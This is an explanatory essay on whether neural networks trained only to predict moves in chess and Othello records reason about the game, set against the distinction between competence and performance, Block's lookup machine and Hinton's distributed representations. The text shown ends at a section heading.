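# Does predicting the next move count as reasoning about the game? Performance and competence in language models

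## What a next-move predictor is, and what performance and competence mean

A next-move predictor is a neural network trained on written records of games, usually chess or Othello, to predict the next move. Each record is a list of moves, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules, and the network is not rewarded for winning. These networks still produce legal moves most of the time, and some play well.

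Researchers disagree about what that play shows. Some regard it as imitation, in which the network has learned only which moves tend to follow which. Others argue that a network could not predict moves so reliably, over so many different games, without an internal model of the board and the rules. A separate philosophical objection is that the moves are symbols that mean nothing to the network, however well it arranges them. Much of the dispute depends on an older distinction between performance, what a system does on given occasions, and competence, the knowledge or capacity that may or may not show in what it does.

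### A game as a sequence of tokens

Language models work on tokens, the units into which a program cuts text. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a chess model on records in UCI notation (short for Universal Chess Interface), which writes each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square where it lands. One of their examples runs:

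e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5

In an example game, White and Black each push a pawn two squares, then each brings out a knight and makes one more pawn move, and White's bishop goes from f1 to b5. The model's input is the sequence e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3 and so on, with nothing marking where one move ends and the next begins. Its vocabulary has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, ten piece symbols and three technical markers.

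Such a record doesn't name the piece being moved, so nothing in "f1b5" shows that it is a bishop. Human players would write Bb5, which names the piece but omits its starting square. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) uses UCI because the starting square lets an experimenter ask about a particular piece. UCI doesn't mark captures either. When White castles kingside, it records only the king's move, e1g1, and the reader has to infer that the rook has moved to f1.

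A full chess position also includes facts that the arrangement of the pieces doesn't show. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which networks must reconstruct the position after every move, with 75 labels per position. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares. The rest cover whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether a pawn can capture *en passant* (a capture that is legal for one move only), and two move counters. A network has to derive all of this from the list of moves. The networks in the benchmark are given the correct position as a training target, which a next-move predictor never gets.

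### What the training rewards

At each point in a record, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A UCI move consists of two tokens, so its probability is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. If the model gives 0.4 to f1 as the next token and 0.5 to b5 once f1 is in place, the move f1b5 has probability 0.2.

Training compares these probabilities with the moves that actually came next. The loss for one game is

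L = −Σ log p(m_t | m_1 … m_{t−1})

where m_t is the move at step t and the sum runs over the whole game. With natural logarithms, an actual move to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A move at 0.2 adds 1.6, and a move at 0.01 adds 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a great many games. This is next-token prediction, and in the strict case it is all the training there is.

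Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per move. A perplexity of 10 means the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely moves. Toshniwal and colleagues measured a perplexity of 23.6 after training on 15,000 games, 11.6 after 50,000 and 7.7 after 200,000. A chess position commonly has around thirty legal moves, so a predictor with a perplexity of 7.7 has learned something about which legal moves people prefer, beyond which moves are legal.

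The loss has a precise minimum. Write q for the true distribution of next moves after a given record, and p for the model's. The expected loss at that step is the entropy of q, which no predictor can remove, plus a term that measures how far p departs from q and vanishes only when the two are equal. Suppose the players pick evenly among n legal moves. The ideal predictor then gives 1/n to each legal move and zero to everything else. If the players are people, it gives each move the share of such players who would choose it, blunders included. At no point does the objective ask for the best move. (A program that always plays the top-ranked move can still do better than a typical player in the data, because different people err in different ways.)

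The loss also doesn't measure how a network arrives at its probabilities. A network that computed the position would have exactly the same L as a vast collection of habits that yielded the same probabilities, so the training objective cannot settle the dispute.

The training data leaves out the board, the rules and the aim of the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Each playable square is one token, and each token starts out as a random list of numbers, so nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to B4. The rules are missing in the sense that the records contain legal moves but no illegal ones labelled as such. The aim is missing because neither the chess vocabulary nor the Othello one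 has a symbol for who won.

### Four kinds of system

Arguments about game-playing AI often run together systems whose training rewarded quite different things.

Some networks learn from random legal games. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million of them. These games contain no strategy to imitate, so the network can learn only which moves are legal.

Other networks learn from games between people. Examples include the chess model of Toshniwal and colleagues and a second version of Othello-GPT, for which Li and colleagues collected about 140,000 championship games. These games reflect the players' plans, popular openings and typical mistakes as well as the rules. Success on familiar positions is therefore harder to interpret, because the network may have trained on very similar ones.

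General language models, the kind behind chatbots, are a more complicated case. Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2024) explains that at their core is a transformer network that learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Game records make up a small part of that text, which also includes rulebooks, annotated games and forum arguments about openings, so we can't claim that such a model was never given the rules. Developers also train these models on other objectives after the prediction stage, and many current models produce written reasoning before giving a move. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes hybrids, which are language models trained on a dedicated chess dataset. When asked to convert a list of moves into a description of the whole board, two baseline models scored below 10% on similarity to the right answer, while the chess-trained model did far better. Results from one language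 model may therefore not apply to another trained on different chess data.

Other networks learn from engine evaluations or from self-play. An engine is a chess program that searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches, and a network can learn to reproduce those scores. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it supplements its network with search. These systems normally receive the board as input. They may well output a probability for each move, but their training rewards good moves or accurate judgements of a position.

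In the strict sense, a next-move predictor is a network that learns only from records of moves, whether those moves were random or made by people. A general language model fits this description for only part of its training, when it predicts moves in the small share of its data that records games. AlphaZero was never trained to predict recorded moves, so its strength is not evidence about what that kind of training can produce.

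### Looking inside the network and scoring its play

Nearly all these models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, first turns each token into a list of 512 numbers. Each layer then updates the list at every position in the record, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. These numbers are called activations. After the last layer, a simple formula converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each pass predicts one token, so a UCI chess model needs two passes to produce a move.

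A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from a network's activations, such as whether a certain square is empty, black or white. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe does well on examples held out of its training, and much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, then the activations carry that information. But the later layers may not use it, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

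An intervention can test whether the model's predictions depend on the board the probe reads. The researcher edits the activations until the probe reads a different board, say one with a single disc flipped, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the predicted moves are now legal on the edited board. Kenneth Li illustrates both tools with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window, unable to see the board, hears people calling out Othello moves and starts calling legal moves of its own. Someone finds birdseed on the sill laid out like the current position, which corresponds to a successful probe. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement, as in a successful intervention.

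Three scores measure a model's play without examining its internals. The illegal-move rate is the share of positions in which the model's top-ranked move breaks the rules. For Othello-GPT it was 93.29% before training, 5.17% after training on championship games and 0.01% after training on random games. The random set was more than a hundred times larger than the championship set, so the gap between the last two figures does not show that learning from strategic play makes a model worse at following the rules. The measure is also lenient, because a model needs only one legal move per position for a perfect score. Toshniwal and colleagues also use a stricter score: where a piece has R legal destinations, they check how many of them are among the model's R highest-ranked squares. The bishop on f1 in the game above has five legal destinations, so they would check the model's top five squares.

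Elo rating measures playing strength from game results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a lead of 200 points means about 0.76. Centipawn loss measures the quality of a single move. It is the difference, in hundredths of a pawn, between an engine's evaluation of the position after its own best move and its evaluation after the move actually played. If the best move would leave White 80 centipawns ahead and the move White played leaves it 30 ahead, the loss is 50 centipawns.

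All three are measures of performance. A rating of 1800 is compatible with many different ways of arriving at moves.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. People get distracted, reach the limits of their memory and change plans mid-sentence, so their ordinary talk reflects the grammar they know only imperfectly. The linguist has to infer the rules of that grammar from such talk.

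Two more of Chomsky's remarks apply to games. Speakers may be unable to state the rules they follow, and what they say about those rules may be wrong. Also, a grammar describes what a speaker knows but not how the speaker constructs a sentence, much as the rules of chess define the legal moves without explaining how a player finds one.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using developmental psychology as the model. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control had been hiding what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because they have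 the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes a real lack of competence much more likely.

Firestone asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which take such obstacles into account. In one of the machine cases, image classifiers label an abstract pattern "crossword puzzle". The classifiers can answer only from a fixed list, which makes the label less absurd than it looks. When people had to choose from a short list of the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up Firestone's point and adds work by Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

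The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the same two words for the opposite worry. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, grants that programs on a laptop outplay every human at chess but still places them "nowhere near human level competence at chess". They cannot explain why one type of move is better than another, or teach the game except as a sparring partner. In 2023 Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, extended the warning to GPT models. When a person does one thing well, we can guess fairly accurately what else that person can do. The same kind of guess fails badly for a program because its ability may be very narrow. The blunders Brooks lists come from early chatbots and are weak evidence about later ones, but his warning does not depend on them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, makes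 a similar complaint about humanoid robots that somersault on floors they were optimised for in training but cannot find their way around an unfamiliar house.

The meaning of "competence" has changed. Chomsky uses it for knowledge of one domain, which behaviour tends to understate, while Brooks uses it for a range of related abilities, which a good score tends to overstate. If competence in chess requires explaining one's moves, then by the same standard most native speakers lack competence in their own grammar, which is the reverse of what Chomsky meant. Brooks is more convincing about breadth, because an ability that disappears when the situation changes slightly was probably never knowledge of the rules. Chomsky's sense is more useful for next-move predictors, with Brooks's demand for generalisation kept as a test of competence.

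### Two opposite mistakes

A model that makes legal moves in thousands of human games may not be following the board, so its success does not establish competence. Human games share common openings and typical piece placements, and a predictor can get many moves right by relying on these patterns. Walker and Lyons found that, among their larger networks, accuracy on unseen human games had mostly levelled off, while accuracy on random legal games of the same length still differed between designs. Those networks reconstructed positions rather than predicting moves, but for either task, a test drawn from familiar play may not distinguish a sound method from one that happens to work on familiar games.

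It is also a mistake to infer from a failure that a model lacks competence. Toshniwal and colleagues wanted to test whether their chess model tracked the knights, by adding the symbol N to the end of a game record and checking which square the model predicted next. That symbol never appears in plain UCI records, so nonsense from a model trained only on them would be caused by the unfamiliar prompt and would not show whether the model tracked the knights. They therefore added piece symbols to some of the training moves, and with the largest training set the resulting model predicted legal starting squares without error. Similarly, a network that represents the position can still produce an illegal move because the notation is awkward or because it is limited to one forward pass per token, so an illegal move alone doesn't show whether the network represents the position.

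Suppose a network trained only to lower L on move records gives high probability to a legal move, or a good one. Does that probability depend on an internal representation of the position and the rules, one that would keep producing correct moves where the records offer no close precedent? Or does it depend on many narrower regularities that agree with the rules on the games people have happened to test? If the network does have such a representation, is using it to pick a move enough to count as reasoning about the game?

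## The view that predicting moves is performance without reasoning

People who think that next-move predictors don't reason usually start from the way training works. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a network only for agreeing with the records.
2. Many different mechanisms could produce that agreement, and some of them involve no reasoning about the game.
3. So a network's good moves are not in themselves evidence that it reasons.

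The argument doesn't establish which mechanism a network has learned, so many critics go too far when they conclude from it that these networks do not reason at all. That conclusion also requires evidence about the mechanism.

A good move is stronger evidence of reasoning when a mechanism without reasoning would be less likely to produce it. The usual move in a famous opening is almost no evidence. A legal move forty moves into a game that nobody has played before is stronger evidence, because many simple mechanisms would fail there. The simplest mechanism without reasoning would look up every answer.

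### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The definition says that a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

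Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on. In a variant, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible answer, and so on. These conversations form a tree, and the machine only has to follow its branches.

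This machine meets the definition, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Block excludes only certain kinds of process, so a machine needn't work the way people do, and Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent.

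In one of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are in effect playing each other.

The parallel with a network trained on human games is close, because the people whose moves it learned to predict were thinking about the position, so a good move from the network may echo their thinking. The parallel is weaker for the version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on random legal games, since no player had a reason for choosing those moves. Block, though, holds that the real defect is the machine's elementary processing, not the echoing. A machine with the same stored conversations that came into existence by cosmic accident would have the same defect and be just as unintelligent. Block leaves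 mostly open what richer processing would consist of, suggesting only that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

One objection is that nobody could build the lookup machine. Block calculates that with 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer when the dispute is about a definition, but it doesn't support the claim that an actual chess network works by lookup.

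The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes the case for psychologism, since the amendment makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If something similar holds for chess, a wide enough range of tests could show whether a network reasons about the game without anyone examining its internal processes.

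### How far a table of games would reach

For chess, we can calculate the point in a game at which lookup stops working. White has 20 possible first moves, and Black has 20 replies to each. The table below gives the number of possible move sequences after each half-move (one move by one side) and compares it with 200,000 games, the largest training set that Toshniwal and colleagues used for their chess model.

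| Half-moves played | Possible sequences | Largest share that 200,000 games could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | all |
| 2 | 400 | all |
| 3 | 8,902 | all |
| 4 | 197,281 | all |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 69,352,859,712,417 | about 3 in a billion |

These shares assume that no two games begin alike. Real games repeat the popular openings, so a table made from them would miss many odd sequences of four half-moves but cover well-known lines much further. It would still have no entry for the position once either player made an unusual move.

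A table could save space by listing positions instead of sequences, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. The 8,902 sequences of three half-moves produce only 5,362 positions. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, considered a "dictionary" of this kind, with the correct move entered beside every position. Shannon estimated the number of entries as

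64! / (32! (8!)² (2!)⁶) ≈ 10^43

The formula counts the ways of placing 32 pieces on 64 squares. It divides by 32! because the empty squares are interchangeable, by 8! for each side's identical pawns, and by 2! for each pair of rooks, knights and bishops. The count is rough, since it includes some impossible positions and leaves out positions that arise after captures. Tromp's modern estimate, in *John's Chess Playground*, is higher, at about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Shannon called the dictionary design unfeasible. A network with a trillion parameters would have one parameter for every 10^31 entries in Shannon's dictionary.

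Another problem with the dictionary as a model of a next-move predictor is that the network receives a list of moves. Before it could look up a position, it would have to work out the position from those moves, which is the ability in dispute. A table that did not work out the position would need an entry for every possible list of moves. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, assuming roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and forty pairs in a game.

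### Many local patterns

A serious version of the view must therefore involve more than pure lookup. In this version, a network learns many local patterns during training and handles an unfamiliar record by combining the patterns that fit it. This is interpolation, which means filling in between known cases.

Suppose a UCI record contains g1f3 and the square f3 doesn't appear again. Only a knight can go from g1 to f3, and the record would show f3 again if the knight had moved or been captured, so it must still be there. A network could learn from such records that f3 is often followed by e5, g5 or d4, without representing a knight or a board. This pattern will sometimes be wrong, as in the example game quoted earlier, where White has a pawn on d4 and f3d4 would be illegal. Another pattern could correct for this by making d4 less likely after d2d4, and a third could make it likely again if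 Black then plays e5d4, because White's knight often recaptures. Thousands of patterns like these might produce legal moves in games that nobody has played.

Block anticipated something like this. He suggested that a program meant to imitate only an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, could combine a fairly small number of stored trees with a bag of tricks. The tricks would be like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", ELIZA would produce one of its "father" replies. A next-move predictor trained on human games has a similarly modest target.

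The problem with this view is that a large enough collection of patterns, with enough exceptions, starts to function like a board, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes a representation of the position. Researchers have found many local rules inside Othello-GPT, for instance, and still disagree about what to call the result.

Relying on patterns also doesn't rule out reasoning. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings in a chess machine and thought this was hardly cheating, because masters play openings from memory too. Masters also know hundreds or thousands of typical situations, and recognising one directs their calculations towards promising moves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that many empiricist philosophers have gone further and held that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience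 could be the basis of rational decision-making. The critics need to show that the network's patterns are too local, so that they work near the training data and fail away from it.

### Parrots, skill and broken rules

The best-known name for the imitation view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how words combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The paper is about the risks and costs of text models, not games. Its description also combines two claims, that a model only stitches words together and that the words mean nothing to it. The second could be true without the first. A network might keep perfect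 track of the board, and so do much more than stitch, while its moves still meant nothing to it. The philosopher John Searle raised this kind of objection against computer programs in general.

The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises generalisation. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. According to the abstract of Chollet's talk (2025) in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026) covers the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests built around unfamiliar problems, and reports his long-standing complaint that popular benchmarks reward memorising vast amounts of data.

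By this standard, a network that follows the main lines of an opening shows skill, and only its play in positions unlike its training data could show more than skill. Chollet doesn't claim that every AI system fails such tests. In a January 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that a system able to pass the original ARC-AGI test has something that "isn't pure memorized skill". The claim about a plateau also covers only pretraining. Models that learn in other ways afterwards, or write out their reasoning before answering, could do well on new problems without refuting it.

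The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses chess as a central example in his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He thinks language models lack a world model, by which he means a stable internal representation of some set of things that a system can keep up to date, as Alan Turing's early chess program updated its board after every move. He says language models manage the opening because it is so heavily documented that anyone can answer e4 with e5 "by statistics alone, without actually understanding chess". By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the models often lose track and start making illegal moves.

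Marcus writes in the essay that he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, and it correctly said that she can't and explained why. Yet in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight. Marcus also reports tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. In these tests, o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from Black's queen, and Acher got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus concludes that these models can repeat the rules of chess without turning them into a working model of the game. He told Communications of the ACM that generative AI works for pattern recognition but not for "the type of formal reasoning you need in chess".

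The queen's illegal jump over the knight doesn't show whether the model failed to apply the rule or had the wrong position, because a player who knows the rule but has lost track of the knight would make the same move. Marcus would count either as a failure to maintain a world model. But a model that tracks the board for thirty moves and then makes a mistake is different from one that never tracked it at all, and a handful of bad games isn't enough to distinguish them. ChatGPT and o3 are also general language models, so their mistakes are weak evidence about a small network trained only on games.

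Newer models have drawn the same complaint. In August 2025, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that Acher had found GPT-5 still struggling with the rules. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), makes a similar diagnosis from ChessBench, a test of how well language models play chess. It rates the models as barely at novice level. Its summary, credited to Claude, attributes their illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the state of the game, which is one plausible explanation.

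Part of Marcus's case rests on how language models store information, not on their errors. Marcus points out that nobody can open a language model and find the data structure that stores the facts about some person, as one could with a database. If a world model has to be explicit in this way, neural networks lack one almost by design, however well they play. If it only has to be information about the board that the network keeps up to date and uses, whether they have one is an open question. Marcus calls the Othello work the only solid result he has seen in favour of such a model, though he still refers to the model as "alleged".

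### What training rewards and what a network learns

The main reply to the imitation argument is that we can't tell what mechanism a network learned just from what its training rewarded. Scott Alexander makes this case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He argues that it "confuses levels of optimization" to call a model "just a next-token predictor". Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but people can use the brains it shaped to solve a maths problem without thinking about sex. Similarly, training a network to predict the next token could produce internal steps that look nothing like a tally of which token tends to follow which.

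Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, but the model does it by a kind of measurement, comparing the number of characters already in the line with the line's expected length. It represents these quantities as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curves.

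The reply targets what Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because we can describe its operations in humbler terms, such as statistics or next-token prediction. By the same argument, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Such a description rules out a capacity only if someone also shows that a system of that kind couldn't have it.

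This is a good answer to critics who say that a network cannot reason about chess because it was trained only to predict the next move. It doesn't show that any particular network does reason. To show that, we would have to study the network, just as we know that evolution gave us minds that can solve maths problems because we have studied people solving them. Some defenders want a stronger conclusion. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) considers a model that has to predict the next symptom in a patient's case history. A weak model can guess "fever" after "cough" because the words often occur together, but the essay argues that a model must eventually encode how the disease works if it is to keep getting more accurate. This claim about what accurate prediction requires may be true, but it needs its own support, and a network can be quite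 accurate without having reached that point.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that results wrap round to 0 after 112. The network soon got nearly all its training examples right but failed on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its errors on new examples suddenly fell almost to zero. When the researchers analysed the finished network, they found a general method that turns addition into rotation around a circle. The network's score on the training examples was nearly perfect both before and after the change, so no one could have told from that score which mechanism it was using. Testing on new examples revealed a change, but the researchers had to analyse the network itself to identify the method.

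Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis about language models, an explanation that stands until evidence refutes it. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no principle to learn. Millière and Buckner think that language models do more than retrieve, because the models can blend patterns into new outputs, but they don't think behaviour alone can show that a model that performs well is competent. Anyone who claims that a chess or Othello network reasons therefore has to show what its activations represent and whether its choice of move depends on those representations.

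## The view that good prediction depends on an internal model of the game

Other researchers think we can guess that a good next-move predictor tracks the board before we look inside it, because tracking the board makes prediction so much easier that training will tend to produce a network that does it. The theory behind this argument comes largely from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who developed it in the 1980s. His best-known demonstration was a network that learned about two families.

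### Patterns instead of single units

The simplest way to represent things in a neural network is to give each one its own unit. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, describes a less obvious scheme, in which each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things.

The main attraction is generalisation. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network whose patterns for the two apes overlap makes this inference automatically, because learning about chimpanzees mostly changes connections that the gorilla pattern also uses. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it weakens the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share. It ends up linking the liking for onions to whatever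 distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

This works only if the patterns overlap in the right places. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenters chose suitable patterns themselves. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could learn suitable patterns on its own.

### The family-tree network

Hinton drew up two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart: Victoria, who is married to James, corresponds to Lucia, who is married to Marco. Twelve relationships, such as mother, uncle and niece, yield 104 facts of the form (Colin, has-mother, Victoria). The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third, so the task resembles next-token prediction on a small scale.

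Each person and each relationship has its own input unit, so nothing in the input shows that Colin and Charlotte are brother and sister. The 24 person units feed into a bottleneck of six units, and the 12 relationship units feed into another six. Both groups of six connect to a central layer of 12 units, which connects to six more, and these activate the 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

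Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, until it got them all right. He then looked at the connections into the six units that code the first person. One unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Another coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. None of these features is stated in the training facts. Most of the other units did not code nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

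None of the six units coded the person's sex. According to Hinton, this was because the answer didn't depend on it. An uncle is male whether he is Colin's or Charlotte's, and one of the relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer.

Hinton tested the network on the four facts left out of training. He ran the whole procedure twice from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. In the lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky put the accuracy at about three quarters, which they describe as good for a choice among 24 people.

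These eight answers are better evidence than their small number suggests. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other people but never with the correct answer, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have tended to pick the wrong people. To answer correctly, the network had to use some structure that the facts share.

### One inference, step by step

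Take the question of who Victoria's father is. A program that reasons with symbols might apply the rule that if x has mother y, and y has husband z, then x has father z. It would look up Victoria's mother, Penelope, and then Penelope's husband, Christopher. Hinton's network has no such rule and doesn't search for a chain of facts. In a slightly tidied version, it works like this:

1. The input units for Victoria and has-father become active.
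2. The person bottleneck converts Victoria into features: English, second generation, Christopher's side of the family.
3. The relationship bottleneck converts has-father into requirements on the answer: male, and one generation up.
4. The central layer combines the two. Second generation and one generation up give first generation, while nationality and branch stay the same.
5. The last bottleneck now codes an English man of the first generation on that side of the family. Only Christopher fits, so his output unit becomes the most active. Penelope is the wrong sex, Andrew is on the other side, and Roberto is Italian.

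The real units have graded activity, and not all of them have such neat labels. Still, the example shows how the network could answer this question without having been trained on the answer. The same connections that lead from Victoria to Christopher also lead from Lucia to her father, so training on either fact improves the network's answers about both.

### Microinferences and memory

Hinton calls a step such as "second generation and one up give first generation" a micro-inference. A unit that performs this step can help with many facts, which uses the network's capacity better than having a separate unit for each fact.

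In the 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues apply the idea to memory. They treat the connection strengths as a very large set of plausible "microinferences" between features. When the network receives part of a pattern, it settles into the complete pattern that violates these microinferences less than similar patterns do. This can be a pattern from its training or a new one that fits the microinferences. The process is the same in both cases, so Hinton and colleagues see "no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction".

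If next-move predictors work this way, it's a mistake to ask, as their critics often do, whether a given move was remembered or worked out. The same connections would produce the usual reply in a famous opening and a legal move in a position nobody has reached before. But a plausible reconstruction can be wrong. In one simulation, Hinton and colleagues taught a network to match 20 strings of letters with "meanings", which were random sets of features. They then removed single units and ran 10,000 tests. The network got 140 wrong, and in 83 of those cases it produced exactly the meaning of another string. A chess network with a slightly damaged or inaccurate representation might similarly choose a move that would be legal in a slightly different position.

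Microinferences also help with a problem left over from the imitation view: a large enough collection of local patterns starts to function like a board. Hinton compared the network's features to scientific terms such as "acid" and "base", which let chemists state general laws. He admitted that scientists wouldn't normally accept a theory made up of "a very large number of statistical 'laws'". So on his account an internal model can itself be a large collection of small rules, but its rules connect features of the position rather than tokens. "A knight on f3 can go to e5 unless a piece of its own colour is there" is such a rule, and it applies however the knight got to f3, whereas "After g1f3, the token f3 is often followed by e5" only connects one token to another.

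### Intuitive and rational inference

The family-tree network reaches its answer in one run. In *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, Hinton (1988) distinguished computations that a network can do by settling once into a stable state from more elaborate ones that require it to settle several times in sequence. In a 1990 paper quoted in *Inference and reasoning* (2016), he called the first kind "intuitive inference" and the second "rational inference".

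In rational inference, by definition, the way things in the world map onto the network's units changes along the way. The number of steps alone doesn't distinguish it from a single settling, which also usually takes several iterations and may reach easy conclusions before harder ones. Hinton's example in 1988 was a room containing a picture of another room. While the network represents the real room, only a few units describe the picture. When attention moves to the picture, the whole network represents the room shown in it, using the same knowledge of rooms. To return to the real room, the network needs some working memory of what it represented earlier.

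In chess, the equivalent would be a player who thinks, "If I take the pawn and the bishop takes back, what then?" The player applies the same knowledge of chess to the imagined position as to the real one, and then has to return to the real one.

A single predicted token looks much more like intuitive inference, because it comes from one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. The lecture slides likewise say that the family-tree network can "intuit" its answer in a forward pass. A move in UCI notation takes two passes, but choosing a destination for an already selected piece hardly counts as remapping the problem. The classification isn't certain, because Hinton was writing about networks that settle. In a transformer, earlier layers could in principle represent the real position and later layers an imagined one, and only experiments can show whether they do. Written reasoning fits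 rational inference better, since each new pass can deal with a different part of the problem.

Intuitive inference may still be a kind of reasoning. According to the slides, people do a lot of commonsense reasoning by "seeing" the answer, and even someone following explicit rules has to see which rule applies. Practice can also make inference more intuitive. Hinton suggested in 1988 that long experience lets a network develop descriptions that make the important regularities of a domain explicit, so that it needs fewer sequential steps. For example, a chess master might see at a glance a move that once took several minutes to find.

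The speed may come with a loss of generality. In the 1990 passage, Hinton notes that a computer can multiply two numbers in a single instruction with dedicated hardware, or more slowly by running a program. The hardware might work for 32-bit numbers but fail for 33-bit ones. If next-move predictors rely on intuitive inference, they may well have similar limits, even where their play is otherwise very good.

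### Why a board would help

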